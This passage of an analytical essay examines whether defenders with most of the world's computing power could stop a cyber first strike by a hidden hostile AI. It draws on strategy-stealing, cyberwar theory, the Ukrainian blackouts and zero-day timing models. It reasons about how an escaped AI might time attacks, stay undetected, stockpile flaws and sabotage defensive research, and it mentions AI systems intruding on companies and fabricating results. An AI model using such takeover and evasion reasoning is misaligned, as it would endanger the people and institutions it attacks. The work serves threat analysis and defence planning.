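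Competing preferences come closest to answering the objection. People want many things besides long-run influence, and Christiano supposes that they spend only a tenth of their resources on it while the AI spends everything. The AI then has 1 unit against 9.9 of their 99, and ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. The same arithmetic applies to chips. If the coalition uses one chip in a hundred for defence and leaves the rest serving customers, it has 0.99 units against the AI's 1 and no longer has a majority. Christiano suggests that a majority could recover some of the lost influence later, for instance by taxing those who save. The coalition could likewise reassign its chips in an emergency, but a first strike might be over before it finished.

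So the reply is only partly right. The three points explain why the AI might choose an attack that the defenders would not, and why the defenders might spend too little on defence. But none of them depends on the AI being hidden, and even a coalition that cared only about security could miss the one route that a hidden AI had found.

Christiano's point about threats also matters for a first strike. If 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 per cent have no way to copy them. An AI with hidden access to two hundred power companies could make such a threat without attacking, which would give up surprise but keep the initiative. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, though he can imagine it being "a big deal".

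The other is coordination. AI systems may have goals that they can state precisely, which would make it easier for them to agree on a compromise and act on it. An AI coalition with 1 per cent of resources might then use them very efficiently, while humans failed to form 99 coalitions that worked as well. Christiano thinks people have reasonable solutions, such as holding a lottery to concentrate influence, dividing gains equally, or leaving some decisions to a vote or a trusted party. These are mostly ways to share gains over years. They would not help much if forty companies had to agree within hours to disconnect from a cloud provider, and how fast real defenders coordinate is a separate question.

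Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it were. Some readers found his exceptions more persuasive than his conclusion. He is concerned with who has influence in the long run, so a week of losses makes no difference if the defenders recover. His approximation fails if the AI makes a lasting gain during that week.

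### Better defences for everyone

Even if defenders cannot respond to an attacker they don't know about, they can still make themselves harder to attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his case for optimism on this kind of preparation. He is replying to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence named Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

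Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet scientists in the same scenario cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, although none would be enough alone.

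Buterin makes a similar argument about hacking. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws. Once such tools are widely available, developers will run them on every program before releasing it, and the attacker will have little left to find. Buterin expects some bugs to survive because people's intentions are hard to specify or because nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

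There is little evidence for this view. Buterin extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person, cannot write secure code, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to people who think a superintelligence could do anything, but it shows only that secure software can be written, not that hospitals, for example, will have replaced their programs from 2014.

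In terms of Lohn's thought experiment about a million weaknesses and a thousand, Buterin assumes that the defender eventually finds every weakness the attacker finds. Even if he is right, the AI would prefer to attack before then.

Buterin also thinks that defenders don't need to be certain of winning, because a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position from attacking. If such an AI values its present position at 50, complete victory at 100 and failure at 0, it gains by attacking only if its chance of victory is above 50 per cent. Deterrence works less well on an escaped AI that expects to be deleted, since it has little to lose.

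Buterin prefers to protect potential targets, or "armor the sheep", rather than hunt down attackers. Hunting every possible attacker requires surveillance and a central authority, which a powerful AI could take over and turn against the people it was meant to protect. Protecting targets can also lengthen G when nobody has detected the attacker. For example, an offline backup makes a hospital harder to destroy whether or not its staff know that an attack is coming.

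Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. For a first strike in cyberspace, the two sides mostly dispute the condition about hacking. Buterin bases his case for it on the secure software he expects defenders to have by then.

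### If the best AIs are all on one side

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armour is better where possible. He points out that societies prevent murder partly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He also thinks a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences.

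His main disagreement is about who would build the defences. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so nearly all of the best AI systems share hostile aims, and people would be asking the attacker to design their defences. Another commenter adds that having hundreds of separate AI companies might not help if they all trained their systems with similar methods and data.

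The researcher Tom Davidson suggests a way to catch an AI that holds back good defensive ideas. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about which ideas were excellent, so the AI could fund impressive projects and neglect the ones that might stop it. Davidson admits that companies probably would not make the effort.

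The participants in the discussion also disagree about whether several hostile AIs would stay united. Lukas Finnveden expects the AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide what they win. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with humans instead. One AI could betray the rest for a reward, and humans can make their promises credible through legal institutions, whereas the AIs would be trusting partners who were planning to break the law. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough, or would know which AI to believe when each accused the others.

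A company with a trustworthy AI may still be behind its competitors. Kokotajlo thinks that, with AI improving so quickly, defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the best system and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

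Davidson answers that an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so a six-month lag seems acceptable. The disagreement may come from different assumptions about how long the attacker needs. If it needs five years to build factories and robots, a rival that is six months behind has time to catch up and intervene. If it needs six hours to copy a hospital group's files and destroy its backups, the rival's AI must already be capable of stopping the attack when it begins. Davidson's point is a strong argument against a quick takeover, but it doesn't show that a rival six months behind could protect the hospital group.

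Kokotajlo also argues that a defender could survive the opening attack and still lose. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, yet be defeated by an army of robots built in the United States and China. This is true, but in his example the hostile AI already controls the world's two largest economies, and an attacker with 1 per cent of the chips would first have to gain that control.

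In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defensive AI will arrive on time just because AI progress is gradual. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Project Glasswing is a partial answer to his doubt, but it exists because Anthropic chose to set it up.

### When a majority is enough

The compute majority is likely to defeat a first strike under these conditions:

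- **Loyal AI.** Most of the defenders' AI systems work for them. A coalition with hostile AI on most of its chips has no majority to use.
- **Work before the attack.** The defenders already use more computing power on defence than the attacker uses on offence. Against an AI with 1 per cent of the world's chips, that means slightly more than one in every hundred of their own.
- **Comparable skill.** Their AI can find nearly all the flaws that the attacker can find, and owners install the repairs.
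- **A majority that survives.** The opening attack leaves most large data centres in the defenders' hands, with enough power and network access to run them.
- **A timely response.** Enough members can identify the attacker's machines and act before it secures an irreversible gain.
- **No decisive hostage.** The attacker cannot force a surrender by threatening something that the defenders are unable to protect or replace.

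Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Thorough repairs leave the attacker fewer ways in, so the coalition doesn't need to respond as quickly, and a fast response can limit the harm from a flaw that everyone missed. But no other condition makes up for disloyal AI, because the defenders would be relying on it to find the flaws, write the repairs and warn of attacks.

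In the story, the hostile AI escaped from one company, so there is some reason to hope that other companies' systems are still loyal. Its targets own few chips, so most of the data centres would survive that morning's attack. The weakest point is probably getting repairs installed. Weeks before the holiday, three defending AI systems might find the same flaw in the hospital software that the attacker found, and the hospital might still not install the patch in time.

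## The view that surprise in cyberspace brings only temporary gains

A first strike might get past every defence and still achieve very little, because hospitals can restore files, power companies can reconnect substations, and the attacker may be unable to use the same route again once its method is known. Some security scholars think cyberattacks usually bring only temporary gains of this kind. Their evidence comes almost entirely from conflicts between states, and a hostile AI differs from a state in ways that may matter.

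### What the attacker does next

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who fear cyberwar consider what attackers could do but not what they would gain. Drivers could run over pedestrians at a crossing, for example, but almost none have a reason to. States use force either to hurt an enemy until it gives way or to seize something directly, such as land. Gartzke thinks cyberattacks do both badly because most of the damage is temporary. Closing airports or shutting down a power grid could be enormously expensive, but engineers would soon fix the problem. The victim would then have little reason to surrender, because surrendering wouldn't recover what it had lost.

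American officials had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 to weaken the US navy long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, fortify what it had taken and negotiate a peace. Gartzke imagines that its aircraft had instead carried "delay bombs", which disable a ship for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would then have started a total war for almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade the American mainland at once. Gartzke thinks a cyberattack is like a delay bomb. It is worth using only if the attacker does something lasting before the effect ends, which usually means sending soldiers. He therefore expects cyberattacks to help strong states against weak ones.

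If he is right, an AI with 1 per cent of the world's chips and no army is badly placed. It might paralyse four hundred organisations in a morning but have no way to exploit the disruption.

Threats would not easily make the AI's gains last. Suppose the AI claims to have hidden access to two hundred power companies. Governments may think it is bluffing, and if it proves its claim by blacking out one city, engineers everywhere learn what to look for. Gartzke calls such abilities "use and lose" and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which remained useful long after everyone knew about them. An attacker with several unrelated ways in could reveal one and keep the rest, though Gartzke expects mainly powerful states to manage this.

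Lucas Kello, in the same issue of the journal, thought that judging cyberattacks by the standards of war missed the danger. *Correspondence*, a later exchange about the two articles, quotes his view that cyberweapons expand the range of possible harm between war and peace. A week without working hospitals could be a disaster even if no government lost power. But Gartzke's standard is the relevant one for an attacker that wants to defeat the coalition.

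Gartzke also allows that a cyberattack could matter without an army if the attacker found another way to weaken its enemy permanently. He thinks the internet is most likely to transform political conflict through spying, where the gains can last because backups can't make stolen information secret again. Lohn similarly notes that people who call the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible may undervalue the information that intruders collect over long periods.

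### Speed, intensity and control

Gartzke explains why disruption may not be worth much, and Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why serious disruption is hard to cause at all. Maschmeyer compares hackers to undercover agents, because both secretly turn an opponent's own systems against it. This is cheaper than war, but the attacker has to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it and gain control without being noticed, and keep that control until the effect occurs. A victim who discovers the intrusion can usually end it.

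These difficulties limit three things. *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it produces its effect. *Intensity* combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects. *Control* is the attacker's power over the system it has entered and over what happens as a result. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, improving one tends to worsen the other two, and that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three.

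Speed and intensity together reduce an attacker's control. In 2014 Ukraine's authorities unexpectedly called a presidential election, which gave hackers linked to Russian military intelligence about two months to sabotage it. The hackers disabled computers at the election commission four days before the vote but overlooked its backups, so staff restored the system in time.

An attacker that wants both speed and control has to accept limited effects. It can quickly deface a website or enter a system it already knows well, but it is unlikely to achieve anything of strategic importance.

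A cyber operation that is both intense and well controlled takes a very long time to develop. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years. Such an operation is of little use in a sudden crisis, and defenders have years to discover it. Even Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

In a later reply to a critic, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A first strike against the whole coalition would be an extreme case.

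Maschmeyer's "speed" includes all the preparation, whereas G in the timing test starts with the first act of the strike. An attacker can therefore be slow in his sense and still have a short G. The attackers behind Stuxnet could have spent five years preparing an attack that took five minutes. The trilemma is a serious problem for an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months, but a less serious one for an AI that can wait undetected.

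### Two blackouts in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested his theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He judged that four of them brought Russia negligible strategic benefit. Two of those four were the attacks on the power grid by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. The exception was the fifth operation, NotPetya, which measurably damaged Ukraine's economy but also spread out of control.

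| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 19 months | 31 months, including work before the first attack |
| Method | Hackers entered commands by hand | Malware issued commands automatically |
| Effect | About 30 substations disconnected; 230,000 people affected | One substation near Kyiv disconnected; 203 megawatts lost |
| Duration | 6 hours | 75 minutes |
| How power returned | Staff switched to manual control | Staff switched to manual control, faster than before |

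The first operation began in May 2014 with emails to employees of the power companies. Although the emails came from a Portuguese university's server and were about Ukrainian railways, somebody opened the attachment. The hackers needed five months to reach the industrial control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. On the day of the attack, they also flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls and later wiped computers to slow the repairs. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success more to luck than to stealth.

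The second attack was more ambitious. The malware could in theory have caused lasting physical damage by disabling the devices that protect electrical equipment. But the hackers had not allowed for the control systems reversing network addresses when they executed commands, so part of the attack sent meaningless messages. The power went out just before midnight, when most people were asleep and most businesses were closed.

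Maschmeyer takes the second attack's longer preparation and weaker result as evidence that greater intensity reduces speed and control. The evidence on control is good, but the evidence on speed depends on when we start counting. Both totals start from the same emails in May 2014, so the 31 months for the second attack include the 19 spent on the first. If we count only the year between the blackouts, the hackers prepared the more ambitious attack faster, presumably because they had learned from the first.

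Two cases also can't show that automation made the attack less effective, because the defenders had learned too and the targets were different. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that automation gave the most damaging cyberattacks in history their scale, and he regards the 2016 blackout as a near miss. He suspects that Mythos or its successor could manipulate industrial equipment as the Russians tried to. The address error is the kind of mistake a patient AI might find by testing its code on the same equipment.

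### The opening shot of an invasion

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is a useful test of Gartzke's argument because an army was ready to follow it up. On 24 February 2022, shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network that managed the modems for one of Viasat's satellite internet services. They sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Viasat said that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to thousands of wind turbines. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but some customers waited weeks for replacement modems.

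The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack, which was probably meant to disrupt Ukrainian military communications at the start of the invasion. Ukrainian officials have given differing accounts of how much harm it did. Any advantage Russia gained was not enough to take Kyiv. In his ChinaTalk interview, Sulmeyer called the attack the war's opening shot but said, without explaining why, that it "wasn't really exploited and leveraged".

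If Gartzke is right, Russia failed to turn a brief advantage into a lasting one before it expired. But Russia had the army that Gartzke thinks an attacker needs, so evidently the attacker must also use its force in the right place while the disruption lasts. The attack also affected customers outside Ukraine, which fits Maschmeyer's claim that attackers lose control when they seek intense effects. Many modems were useless until someone replaced them, but modems are easy to replace, and permanently damaging a device gives the attacker an irreversible gain only if the owner can't get another in time.

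### Does AI loosen the trilemma?

Under Maschmeyer's trilemma, an attacker of a given ability must trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A more capable attacker could do better on all three than a less capable one and still face that trade-off. AI could therefore make a first strike much more dangerous without disproving his theory, although he says that simultaneous gains in all three would support his opponents' view.

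The first Ukrainian blackout suggests what AI might change. The operation took 19 months, including 14 months of learning. If an AI had cut the learning to one month, the operation would have taken 6 months. Copies of the AI could also have studied 200 power companies at the same time, which would take a state 200 teams of experts.

However, more victims still mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each company has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the intruder before the strike, independently of the others. With one victim, the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of staying hidden. With two hundred, the chance that nobody notices is

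0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 per cent. To have an even chance of staying hidden from all two hundred, the AI would have to reduce each company's chance of noticing to about 0.35 per cent. Of course, noticing an intruder helps little if the victim does nothing, as in Ukraine.

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers mainly need to deceive while defenders mainly need to detect. He thinks current AI models are excellent at detection but poor at original, cunning behaviour, so they make attacks faster and cheaper without making the most difficult ones more likely to succeed.

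One of his examples is a Chinese state-sponsored operation in 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against only a few. The AI relied almost entirely on publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and it sometimes reported passwords it had made up. If three of the 30 attacks had succeeded, an AI with the same success rate would have to attack 4,000 organisations to break into 400, and the 3,600 failures could warn everyone else.

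The essay is weaker on what newer models can do. Maschmeyer thought humans probably still had an edge in finding the most valuable flaws, but Mythos's discoveries make that doubtful. This doesn't refute his main argument, since he counts finding flaws among the tasks AI does well. Staying hidden in a well-defended network for months is a different task, and an operation from 2025 is poor evidence of whether AI can do it. His forecast also depends on both sides adopting AI, defenders installing patches faster, and AI developers continuing to build the same basic kind of model.

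Maschmeyer makes one important exception. As attacks become harder, he writes, some actors may take greater risks and attempt a single dramatic strike. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he reasons that defensive AI can learn an attacker's methods from one operation and block them in the next, so the attacker may prefer to use everything it has at once. He expects such an attack to carry the greatest risk of losing control, and he wants intelligence agencies to prioritize discovering preparations for one. On his theory, the kind of attack a hostile AI would need could become more tempting even as it became less likely to work.

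Maschmeyer also expects attackers to have a short period of advantage before AI strengthens defence. Many organisations adopt new defences slowly because they concentrate on meeting formal security rules. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, safety restrictions prevented Anthropic's models from helping the company analyse the attack, so it used Chinese models instead. In the longer term, he expects large organisations to become much harder targets, while small ones that can't afford good AI defences remain exposed.

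An attacker that expects this period to end has a reason to strike early. Gartzke describes similar reasoning by Japan's leaders in 1941, who expected their position to get worse. They were right about that, but attacking still led to their defeat.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports Maschmeyer only in part. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article stresses that the AI was noisy, carrying out 17,600 actions in four days, and that the company's AI agents detected it quickly. But the intruding AI also found a zero-day without human help. An AI planning a first strike would have more reason to be quiet than one trying to do well on a test. It might also need far less than four days, since the AI in the hospital example finished in six hours.

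Maschmeyer suggests exploiting AI's weaknesses, for instance by filling a network with false targets that waste an intruder's time or hidden text that gives it misleading instructions. Such traps could lengthen G even against an attacker nobody has noticed. They would work less well against a more capable AI that had learned to expect them.

### An attacker unlike a state

Fear of punishment is only a small part of Gartzke's case. A hostile AI may not behave like Russia or Japan, or fear retaliation as states do, so the modest attacks of the past may understate what a reckless attacker could do. But the effects of its cyberattacks would wear off just as quickly.

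A hostile AI may also gain directly from breaking into computers. A state that takes over an enemy's server still has to turn that access into something it wants, such as a concession, whereas an AI can run copies of itself on the server. Gartzke says in a footnote that aggression would be everywhere if harming people were rewarding in itself, as it is for vampires, who feed on their victims. Capturing a data centre could be rewarding in itself for an AI, which weakens his prediction that cyberattacks will favour states that already have strong armies. But the AI might still lose the data centre, because the owners can cut the power.

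An attacker that only wants to cause chaos does not need control. It can choose speed and intensity and accept whatever happens, so the trilemma constrains it much less. An attacker that wants to rule afterwards must be more careful, because it might disable computers that its own copies are using.

The number of targets may matter more. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours partly because the attacks were limited and the grid still had manual controls. If thousands of organisations needed the same specialists and spare parts at once, some would wait much longer, and damage that a single victim could repair quickly could persist across the group for months. No attack in Maschmeyer's study properly tests this. His point about secrecy still applies, because preparing thousands of intrusions in advance gives each victim a chance to notice.

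Finally, a temporary disruption can help an attacker make a lasting gain. In the hospital example, the best defence finished in 9 hours, one hour ahead of the AI. Suppose the AI also floods the hospital's telephone lines, as Sandworm did to the power companies, and this slows the response by 2 hours. The response now takes 11 hours, so the AI finishes an hour before the defence. The telephones work again by evening, but the AI has already copied the files and destroyed the backups. The AI no longer needs an army to follow up the disruption, as long as its gain is irreversible.

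## How long secret software flaws last and when an attacker should use them

The AI in the hospital example has to break into the hospital's systems before it can copy any files, and it has to do so at the hour it has chosen. A stockpile of zero-days helps with both. Working on its own machines, the AI can find the flaws months ahead and write an exploit for each one, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The hospital might patch a known flaw the day before the attack, but it has no patch to install for a zero-day.

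A secret software flaw can become useless to an attacker over time. Somebody else may find and report it, the software's maker may happen to rewrite the faulty code, or the target may switch to another product. Using a flaw can also reveal it, since investigators will study how the intruder got in. The attacker therefore has to choose between using a flaw now, perhaps on a poor opportunity, and waiting for a better one at the risk that the flaw will no longer work.

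### Use it or keep it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turn this choice into a small mathematical model. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees the current stakes, s, which are what it would gain by using the flaw at once. It doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely the different values are. The model has four other quantities:

- P, or persistence, is the chance that the flaw still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
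- S, or stealth, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- w is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- V is the value of holding the flaw before the year's stakes are known.

An attacker that uses the flaw gets s now and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next year. An attacker that waits gets nothing now and has a chance P of still holding it. Using the flaw is at least as good as waiting when

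s + wSV ≥ wPV

which is the same as

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the threshold, T. P − S is how much using the flaw raises the risk of losing it, and wV is what the flaw would have been worth next year.

V depends in turn on the threshold, because it averages over years in which the attacker strikes and years in which it waits. If G(T) is the average gain in the years when the stakes reach T, then

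V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They then reach the threshold T with probability 1 − T, and average (1 + T)/2 when they do. Let w be 0.9 and S be 0.3. If an unused flaw has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, V is about 0.82 and T is about 0.44, so the attacker lets about 44 per cent of opportunities pass. If that chance falls to 50 per cent, V drops to about 0.70 and T to about 0.13, so the attacker lets only about 13 per cent pass.

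Faster rediscovery therefore makes a secret flaw less valuable and gives its owner less reason to wait. An attacker that never waited would get about 0.68 in both cases. Being willing to wait adds 0.13 when the flaw is likely to last but only 0.01 when it isn't. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-days to have this effect, because more people hunting for flaws would rediscover one another's flaws sooner.

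The threshold also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal who steals card numbers gains about the same on any day and should start immediately. In international politics a few events matter far more than the rest, so an attacker should wait for one of them. An AI planning a single decisive strike is an extreme case, because on most days the strike would fail and the stakes are close to zero. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times.

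The model's historical cases are less convincing than its algebra. Stuxnet fits well, because it relied on four zero-days, any of which might have expired, and it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. Under the model, such a weapon should be used early, and its makers apparently did so. In an example from trade, by contrast, China made the mistake of using up a lasting advantage for a small gain. In 2010 it controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials and cut them off during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers.

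However, Axelrod and Iliev have to guess P and S after the event. To explain why Chinese hackers used their tools when the stakes were unremarkable, they suggest that the hackers may have expected the tools to expire soon or many targets not to notice. That could be true, but if P and S can be guessed freely enough, the model can explain almost any timing.

### How long secrets lasted before AI

An attacker needs a realistic value of P to use the model. Axelrod and Iliev thought it was close to 1 for flaws in web browsers, citing evidence that others had rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of them in three years. Two studies published in 2017 suggested that secret flaws are less likely to last, though their figures differed.

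In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private group of developers had built up between 2002 and 2016. Using 127 of these, they estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone exposed a flaw it relied on. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing they tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the code was open, reliably predicted which exploits would last. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the stockpile.

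In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the developers of four open-source products. Of 2,679 records, almost all of serious flaws, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 flaws reported to software developers |
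| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider discloses a flaw the group was keeping secret | A second party reports the same flaw |
| Rediscovered within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for the Chrome browser, 20.2% for Android |
| Rediscovered within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

Part of the disagreement comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their yearly figure. Their estimate of a 6.9-year life assumes that an exploit faces the same risk of exposure at every age. That implies a risk of

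1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5 per cent

a year, close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found. The lower figure of 5.76 per cent is a median across years, and it counts the whole stockpile, including exploits of uncertain status and some that had stopped working on current versions for other reasons. But this doesn't explain the gap at three months, where the same constant risk would give about 3.5 per cent.

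The remaining gap probably reflects what each study could observe. Herr and colleagues saw only flaws that somebody had reported, which may be easier to find than those that professionals keep for attacks. They also stopped counting once a patch was public, and they could not count criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet. The records also omit some public discoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but the software developers' list credits only one.

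For an attacker with a private stock of secret flaws, Ablon and Bogart's sample is the closer comparison, though it is small and outsiders can't check it. Herr and colleagues first suggested that flaws the US government kept secret, and others then rediscovered, might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed the calculation behind that estimate three months later because nobody outside government knows enough about what such a stockpile contains.

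Both studies describe a period when people, with some automated help, did most of the searching.

### Do different AI systems find the same flaws?

If defending AI systems find every software flaw the hostile AI has stockpiled, defenders can fix them all before it strikes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the defending systems would find many of these flaws if they ran many searches and the attacker's AI weren't far better than theirs.

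*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared many AI models searching the same code, with two runs of each configuration. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. Only 38 were found by just one model, and the other 86 per cent were found by two or more. That is far above the rates from 2017, although the comparison is loose because here every model deliberately searched the same code. The best configuration found only 160 flaws, so a defender relying on it alone would have missed 105 that somebody else's AI could find.

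Cheap models can help find flaws too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten inexpensive models software containing real flaws that AI systems had already discovered. Together, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, but no single run did. Four passes by one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one pass, and dividing the passes among different models worked even better, because the flaws they miss only partly overlap.

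Repeating a search helps less with familiar kinds of flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, models matched 158 findings from the company's scanner, 134 of which appeared in all five repeated runs. Nearly half of the models' other reports appeared only once. Some of those may be real flaws that the scanner missed, and others are probably false alarms.

Some flaws seem to be out of reach for whole groups of models. *QuiLL* (2025) found that the models it tested succeeded on largely the same flaws and all failed on several others. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers told three models which file to examine for each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The paper cautions that Mythos may have had a better search procedure or a larger budget, so the result doesn't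 prove that Mythos was simply more capable.

So a single value of P for the whole stockpile is probably misleading. A flaw that most models can find may last weeks, while one that only the best model can find may last until the defenders have a model as good. The attacker could estimate which flaws will last by running publicly available models on the same software. It would use or discard the flaws those models found and save the rest. The developers in Ablon and Bogart's study had no such test. The test is imperfect, however, because the attacker can't run a model that only defenders have.

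A flaw can also stay on the hospital's computers after someone has found it. The security company Chainguard reports in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that many of the flaws AI finds affect only old versions of software. The developers fixed these flaws in the current version, sometimes years ago, without announcing that they were security problems, so security scanners don't flag them and the old versions keep running. Chainguard sells safer versions of open-source software and so has an interest in reporting this problem, but Ablon and Bogart noticed something similar. Rewritten code had disabled 21 of their 207 exploits in current versions, but those exploits still worked on older ones. An attacker whose victims update slowly can count on a higher P than the research on current software implies.

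### Plans that depend on several flaws

Axelrod and Iliev treat everything an attacker needs for one target as a single resource with a single P, the probability that the resource will still be usable in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now. A strike on four hundred organisations may need many separate secrets, and P for the whole strike would then depend on whether the attacker needs all of them or can substitute one for another.

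Suppose a plan needs ten flaws, each in a different product. If flaws are lost at Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.76 per cent a year, the chance that all ten last a year is 0.9424^10, or about 55 per cent. If each has only an even chance of lasting, the chance that all ten do is less than 1 in 1,000. At those same odds, an attacker who needs only one of the ten has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of keeping at least one.

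These figures assume that defenders find each flaw independently. AI makes that less likely, because a new model may find many flaws in the same month. In an extreme case, a new defensive model has a 50 per cent chance of finding all ten flaws and otherwise finds none. An attacker that needs any one of the ten then has a 50 per cent chance of still having it, down from near certainty. An attacker that needs all ten also has a 50 per cent chance, up from almost zero. Correlated discovery therefore hurts an attacker that relies on spare flaws and helps one whose plan needs many flaws at once.

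It also gives the whole stockpile a single expiry date. In the earlier example, an AI facing stakes of 0.3 would wait if P were 0.9, since the threshold is 0.44. If it then learned that defenders were about to get a much better model, and P fell to 0.5, the threshold would drop to 0.13 and the AI should strike now. If it were sure that the new model would find every flaw, the threshold would be zero and any gain would justify an attack. An announcement like that of Project Glasswing could therefore prompt an attacker that already has a stockpile to strike, so defenders might do better to begin their search before they announce it.

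A hostile AI has something else to lose, however. In the model, using a flaw puts only the flaw at risk, but a strike that revealed a hidden AI could also lead people to find and delete it. If C is the expected cost of being exposed, the AI should strike only when

s ≥ C + w(P − S)V

where V is now lower, because each future use would carry the same cost. An expiring stockpile reduces only the second term. If C is large, the AI should let its flaws expire and look for new ones. If it expects deletion soon anyway, C is small, and the loss of its stockpile could be enough to make it attack. The pressure to use flaws before they expire is therefore most dangerous in an AI that already has little future to protect.

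If an attacker uses the same flaw against many victims, the first victim to understand the intrusion can warn everyone else who runs the software, so S for later victims may be close to zero. With S at zero, the thresholds in the earlier example rise to 0.51 when P is 0.9 and 0.24 when P is 0.5. The attacker then has more reason both to wait for a good moment and to attack everyone at once when it comes.

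### Finding new flaws during the attack

An attacker that can quickly replace lost flaws has much less reason to save one for later. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) suggest in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers could search for flaws during an operation, rather than months in advance as they have had to until now.

A small change to the model shows what this does to timing. Let r be the chance that the attacker replaces a lost flaw with an equally good one by the next period. A flaw that it leaves alone is then available next time with probability P + (1 − P)r, and one that it uses with probability S + (1 − S)r. The difference between these is

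(1 − r)(P − S)

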